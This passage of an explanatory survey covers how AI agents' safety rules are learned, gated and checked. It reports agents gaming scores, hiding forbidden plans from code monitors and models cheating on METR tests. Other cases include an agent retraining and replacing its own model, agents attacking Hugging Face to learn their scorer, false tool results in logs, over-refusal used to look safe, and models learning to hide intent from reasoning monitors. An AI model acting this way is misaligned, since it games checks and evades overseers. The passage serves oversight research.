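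The safety verdicts in these conversations came from a fixed program that checked for forbidden patterns of calls. A developer who has such a program can run it on the replayed traces instead of asking a model to compare them. Comparison by a model is more useful for harms that nobody has written a rule for yet.

### Rules inferred from danger warnings

An agent might also write the missing rule itself. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how little feedback this takes. The method, EPO-Safe, never changes the model's weights. In the grid puzzles, the model attempts a task three times and receives the visible reward and a warning for each dangerous step. Each warning is a single bit and gives no reason. The model then rewrites a short list of rules, and only this list carries over to the next round.

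In one puzzle, a box blocks the short route to the goal. Pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck, earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. A detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both measures. After one round, the agent wrote that entering the box's cell from the north is dangerous and entering it from the west is safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the third round was zero in all five puzzles. In five text-based tasks, such as migrating a database, neither Claude nor Gemini 3 Flash received any warnings in the third round.

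The bit comes from a program in the simulator that compares the visible reward with the hidden one, or looks for a particular event, such as the agent stepping on a button that disables its off switch. Somebody had therefore already defined danger in code, and the agent worked out how to describe it in words. Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous step is easier than explaining it, and suggests that human reviewers or automated monitors could provide the bit outside a simulator. Using reviewers would mean relying on human labels. A rule-based checker would avoid this, but the agent could then learn only how to comply with rules that people had already written.

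Gallego also reports that reflecting on reward alone makes safety worse. The clearest case is a boat race in which the agent should travel clockwise. The agent began with a safe route and a hidden score of 20, which fell to 0 after the first rewrite and −10 after the second. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent did not give up safety for a higher reward.

The other tasks do not show a general decline. In the box puzzle, the reward-only agent stayed about as unsafe as before. In a task about support tickets, Claude's median hidden score was −1 after reflection on reward, compared with −10 under fixed instructions. The comparison also has a flaw, because the reward-only agent read "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even a dangerous one. This false reassurance could do more harm than giving no safety information.

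The method tolerates random false alarms fairly well. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the final hidden score fell by 15% on average. Two puzzles were unaffected, but the score fell by 59% on another, in which the agent should behave the same with or without a supervisor. The model had been told that warnings could be noisy, and one of its rules was to count an action as dangerous only if the warning recurred in at least two attempts. This rule would not filter out a false alarm that recurs every time. Gallego did not test missed warnings.

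### Three designs for admitting a change

Once an agent can propose rules or programs, the developer needs a way to decide which of them take effect. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) lets an agent tighten its own permission rules but requires a person to approve any loosening. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a model rewrite the agent's whole program if software proves that the new program obeys fixed rules. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) revises the agent's safety instructions and then trains the model to use them.

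| | Soni | Banerjee and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can change | Permission rules | The agent's program and the models it calls | Safety instructions, skills and the model's weights |
| What stays fixed | The tests for proposed changes | The formal rules | The tools and their interfaces |
| Stricter rules | Automatic after tests | Only the user can add them | Automatic if test scores improve |
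| Looser rules | A person decides | Only the user can allow them | Automatic if test scores improve |

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before release, whereas the gates described so far check individual calls. Soni's software also has a gate that checks individual calls. It issues a single-use permission for each approved action, and the tools reject any action without one. The agent can propose changes only to settings such as thresholds and blocked categories, because the proposal format has no way to refer to the tests. A program determines whether a proposal is stricter, replays stored cases, and discards the proposal if its measured effect differs from the predicted one.

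The evidence for automatic tightening is one example, in which the software lowered the risk threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59. The evidence for the permission mechanism is broader. None of the 432 injection attacks in a test caused a real action. Soni also checked all 291 states of a small formal model and found no way for an action to bypass the gate, while the same check caught three deliberately broken versions. The model covers the permission logic but not the learned component that scores risk.

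To check that the formal model matched the code, Soni replayed one million traces through the model, which accepted them all. The abstract of the first version, *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), calls these traces recorded, but the body of both versions describes them as synthetic and legal. The replay therefore shows only that the model rarely rejects legal traces. To test whether the model would wrongly accept an illegal trace, the replay included one hand-built example, which the model rejected. All the results are Soni's own, and the planned trial deployment and outside attack challenge were not complete at publication.

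A later version applies release gates to changes in ability, which can't be clearly classed as "stricter" or "looser". It accepts a change only if independently checked accuracy rises and the change passes attack tests. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after it adopted a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that raised only the model's confidence and another that lowered accuracy.

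Banerjee and colleagues allow much larger changes. A planner model writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and attaches a contract to every call to a language model. In a banking agent, a contract might require the output to be either a payment to a payee the user has named or a question to the account holder. The program samples up to five outputs and returns the first that meets the contract. If none does, it runs a fallback that Dafny has already proved compliant, such as asking for the account number. The contract therefore holds whatever the model's weights are, so the developer can train the model without repeating the proof. The proof still depends on the checkers and background assumptions that people supply.

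Banerjee and colleagues used the rule checker from Agent-C, the system described earlier that checks calls as the model generates them, on τ²-bench. Using Qwen3-8B, they ran the same search for a better program with and without the rules.

| | Retail: violations | Retail: task success | Airline: violations | Airline: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76.3% | 11.3% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
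| Agent-C | 0% | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% |
| Program search without the rules | 10.3% | 49.4% | 25.5% | 44.7% |
| Program search with the rules | 0% | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% |

Like Agent-C's 100% conformance, the zeros follow from the design. The more informative result is that the rules did not reduce task success, although the gain over the unconstrained search was only three or four tasks in each domain. Banerjee and colleagues did not train the model on these tasks because the traces were too long. They trained only on mathematical word problems, where the contract required a valid expression, and accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. The claim that training preserves compliance has therefore been tested only in mathematics, and for customer-service agents it rests on a proof.

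In another task, agents had to add annotations to a program so that Dafny could verify it, but some cheated by altering the program instead. On one test set, the constraint reduced the share of outputs that did this from 5.1% to zero and raised the share of genuine successes from 84.8% to 97.0%.

Mao and colleagues change one instruction or skill at a time. They run the old and new versions on the same tasks and accept the change if the average score rises by a set margin without any decline in safety, ordinary task success or execution quality. They then fine-tune the model on runs that pass both safety and task checks, and continue with reinforcement learning under the revised instructions.

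For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and success on ordinary tasks rose from 59.79% to 61.86%. If the test used all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, that rise amounts to two more tasks completed. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 28.98% to 83.83%. These figures are for the combined method, so they do not separate the effect of the revised instructions from the effect of training.

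### What a stricter rule costs

Soni's tighten-or-loosen rule has a simple justification. If A(R) is the set of calls that the rules R allow, then new rules R′ are stricter when

A(R′) ⊆ A(R)

A stricter set never allows a call that the old one refused, so on a fixed collection of calls, the false pass rate f cannot rise and the false alarm rate a cannot fall. J improves only if f falls by more than a rises.

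When Yu and colleagues repaired the Slack rule, the change stopped the attacks that had been getting through, but the agent then succeeded on only a quarter as many ordinary tasks as before. Because the change tightened the rule, Soni's rule would not have required a person to approve it.

Soni's tests offer some protection because they also compare false alarms on stored cases. On three collections of these cases, a self-adjusting gate cut the rate of missed detections from 50–67% to zero without raising any false alarms. Some tightening therefore has little downside, at least on these cases. However, Soni gives no count of extra notifications or delayed work for the change from 0.80 to 0.59.

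Such tests can miss small losses, which can add up. Suppose each new rule wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted calls that remain. A test with 50 permitted calls has a 61% chance of including none of the blocked ones. After 20 such rules, the agent can make only 82% of the permitted calls. If the blocked calls are spread at random, a task that needs five different calls is then possible only 37% of the time. The automatic process cannot reverse these losses, so someone has to notice that the agent can no longer do some tasks and approve a looser rule. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would make the accumulated loss easier to see.

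A stricter rule can also lead to less safe behaviour. An agent that can no longer use the payment tool may send the money through a general web-request tool that the checker does not cover. If the new rule blocks the tool that sends receipts, every payment breaks the requirement to send a receipt. The guarantee that tightening a rule is safe applies to forbidden calls but not to actions the agent must take.

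Many changes are neither stricter nor looser. Replacing "confirm every payment to a new payee" with "confirm every payment above 100" newly forbids some calls and newly permits others. Soni avoids most of this problem by restricting proposals to settings that a program can compare by strictness, but notes and skills in ordinary language have no such ordering. In one of Gallego's puzzles, the agent added "Expand avoidance zone on any warning" to its rules. This did no harm there because the grid had a detour, but in a narrower grid the same rule could make the goal unreachable.

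If a rule's verdicts also train the model, false alarms can teach the agent to avoid a tool, and it may keep avoiding the tool even after a person loosens the rule.

Mao and colleagues reject changes that reduce success on ordinary tasks. But their procedure can also loosen a rule without a person's approval, so its safety depends on whether the test tasks include the attack that the old rule stopped. A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring a person to approve every loosened rule and testing every tightened rule on permitted work. None of these studies compares the combination with either approach alone.

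Whether to favour tightening a rule depends on whether a wrongly blocked action is easier to repair than a wrongly allowed one. A bank customer can usually pay a delayed bill the next day but may never recover a fraudulent transfer, so automatic tightening makes sense during an attack. For an agent that refers patients to specialists, a blocked referral can be the more serious mistake. One compromise is to let a stricter rule take effect at once but expire after a day unless a person confirms it. Because the expiry would loosen the rules, a person would have to approve this arrangement in advance.

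## Observations from laboratories and deployed agents

AI companies already use automatic checks to choose between research results, measure model capabilities and select agent activity for review. People have found many unintended flaws in these checks, whereas researchers planted the flaws in the arithmetic experiments deliberately.

### Agents that do alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to work as a researcher. Its job was to find training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and obeying planted instructions. Five agents worked on one kind at a time, for up to 48 hours, and each repeated the same steps:

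1. The agent reads a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes the training code and a short paper that describes the method.
3. One monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or text from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper.
4. The approved code trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
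5. A separate evaluator tests the result on three to five benchmarks and posts the score.

For each benchmark, the evaluator computes how much of the possible improvement the training achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.00. The agent's score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so uneven results lower it. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an arithmetic mean of 0.34 but a geometric mean of 0.17, and if one benchmark shows no improvement, the score is zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to an additional, held-out benchmark.

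For all ten kinds of behaviour, the leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

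Avoidance also appeared in a separate week-long run, in which twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. A model judge scored its conversations. The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues had set a limit on refusals of harmless ones. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 exceeded this limit. The best of them scored 48.02, compared with 21.61 for the best submission that passed every check. Without the limit, the search would have picked a model that looked safer but was less willing to help.

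A search through hundreds of candidates tends to use whatever margin a check allows. Even the winner refused slightly more than the original model. The rule rejected a submission only if the whole confidence interval for its refusal score was above 1.024, and the winner's began at exactly 1.024.

After the main runs, Chen and colleagues looked for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read each log in chunks and gave every chunk a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then read in full every run with at least one chunk scored 4 or 5, whether or not the attempt had worked. This process identified 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise the score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves code. Some runs involved more than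 one of these behaviors. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and none became a reported result.

The scores never updated Claude's weights, so the agents already had the tendency to cheat and didn't learn it from this loop. The most common offence also requires only some randomness in the scores, not a flaw in the scoring program. If repeated scores of the same model have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true value.

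The 2.4% figure probably underestimates total cheating, because the second reading removes false alarms but can't catch cheating that the first judge missed. If the first judge missed a third of the cheating runs, as the model judge in the VIGIL tests missed a third of violations, the true share would be about 3.7%. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

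### Tests that experts had checked

The task-success score in a training loop is also a program, and it can be wrong even when experts have reviewed it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, each with hidden tests that check whether an agent's code change is correct. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the sample. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't specify. In one case, the tests load a function by a name the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In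 another 18.8% of the sample, the tests checked for features that the description didn't request.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. This is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. OpenAI's choice of sample also determined which errors the audit could find. The sample contained many problems with tests that reject correct work, because such tests make a problem look hard. Models would have solved most problems with tests that accept wrong work too consistently for those problems to be included.

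OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

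The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the set, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. False passes are easier to overlook than false alarms because they produce no error message to investigate.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, solving every sound task earns only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests probably explain some of those passes. Others may come from a model guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require. On the older set, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce reference solutions or details of the problem text for some tasks.

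Models may also copy solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' histories. A trace check can catch this because opening the history takes a tool call, but it can't catch a model that remembers a solution, since that leaves no event in the log.

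In training, such faults would be systematic errors. For example, if the tests accept only one function name, GRPO rewards the runs that happened to use it and penalises correct solutions that used another name.

### How cheating changes a measurement

Deciding what to do with a cheating run can matter more than any other step in an evaluation. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

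| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for gaming the test. The standard figure also depends on the cheating detector, because every cheating run the detector misses counts as a success and raises the estimate.

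METR believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks also influences how often a model cheats, so the rate describes a model in a particular test. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.)

### Conditions for a trustworthy trace

Agents can also act on the systems that train and score them. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that was given a routine maintenance task and, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and future copies of the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three investigators spent six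 days at OpenAI, found that the reason the agents gave most often for joining in was to learn how the program that scored them worked.

If agents might try to influence the scorer, a trace is good evidence only when they can't affect what it contains or how a program judges it. This requires that the environment writes it, the agent can't change it afterwards, the trace contains every event that the rules mention, and the agent can't edit the checker.

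The environment writes the trace only if the software that carries out a call also records the call and the tool's result. In the banking example, the record of a payment should come from the bank's server, not from a program on the agent's own machine. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that some transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained false tool results, although the investigators saw no successful edit of the source record.

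Write-once storage lets programs add entries but not alter or delete them. OpenAI recommends it for agent transcripts in its September guidelines on reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also preserves false entries, so the recorder still has to be reliable.

It is harder to check that a trace is complete, because an unrecorded event leaves nothing in it to find. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside evaluators found a way for hundreds of agent actions to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

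A developer can test for gaps in a trace by comparing it with an independent record. If the bank's ledger shows 500 payments by the agent and the trace contains 497, three payments went through a route that the trace doesn't cover.

Locking a checker's file doesn't fully protect the checker. If a model judge runs on the same weights as the agent, and the agent can retrain those weights, it can change its own judge, perhaps without intending to. A fixed program avoids this, as does a judge with a separate copy of the weights that the agent can't access. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify a model at all and how the modified model is approved, which amounts to a release gate. Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to code. Approval covered one exact version, any edit cancelled it, and the evaluator would not score unapproved work.

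The agent may still be able to read the rules. This does little harm if the rules are correct, because the agent can pass only by complying, but it makes any gaps in them easier to find. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks would produce the main score but hid the questions.

A trace that meets all four conditions can still receive the wrong verdict. Many tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct work, even though they were hidden from the models during each attempt.

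### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal things that the tool calls don't. For example, an agent that resubmits an unchanged method might be honestly checking whether a result holds up. But one agent in the study by Chen and colleagues described the practice in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which shows that it was not making such a check.

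OpenAI's guidelines advise against using such statements in training. The Indian Express reports that automated graders, the programs or models that score runs during reinforcement learning, should not see the reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

A small calculation shows how agents could learn to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 and cheating earns 1.0, and the grader can recognise cheating only when the reasoning mentions it. With a penalty of 1 for recognised cheating, cheating openly earns 0, honest work earns 0.7 and cheating without mentioning it still earns 1.0, so the agent still gets the highest reward by cheating, provided its reasoning doesn't mention it.

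In experiments OpenAI described in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for applying no reward to the reasoning. Training rewards a model for keeping signs of bad intent out of its output, but those signs may still appear in the reasoning if no reward applies to it.

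The separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders saw the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Monitors can still read the model's reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) counts a model that states its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A monitor can stop a run or alert a person, as long as its verdict doesn't feed back into the reward. The same caution applies to rejection sampling, because if a developer discards every run with suspicious reasoning and fine-tunes on the rest, the model learns from runs whose reasoning looked innocent, including any in which it cheated without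 saying so. Rules that check only tool calls, results and user messages don't put this direct pressure on the reasoning, because they don't take it as input.

### Why these cases give no overall rate

Somebody noticed each of these failures. The Hugging Face attack was discovered and investigated, but nobody can count the incidents that left no visible damage. Irregular designed its experiment to find out whether an agent would replace its own model, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The 39 cheating runs are reported with a total, but they all come from one model on one kind of task.

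A fall in detected failures would also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot, even if no agent sabotages the work. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe.

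Estimating a rate requires looking at activity that nobody had reason to suspect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes one such procedure, which OpenAI published in October 2026. A cheap first screen flags suspicious activity, and a random 5% of what it passes goes to a closer review anyway. (OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents skip the screen and go straight to a model reviewer.)

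Suppose the screen passes 100,000 items and a review of 5,000 of them finds five problems. The best estimate is that the screen missed about 100 problems, with a 95% interval from roughly 30 to 230. This assumes the reviewer catches every problem in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half, the estimate doubles to 200.
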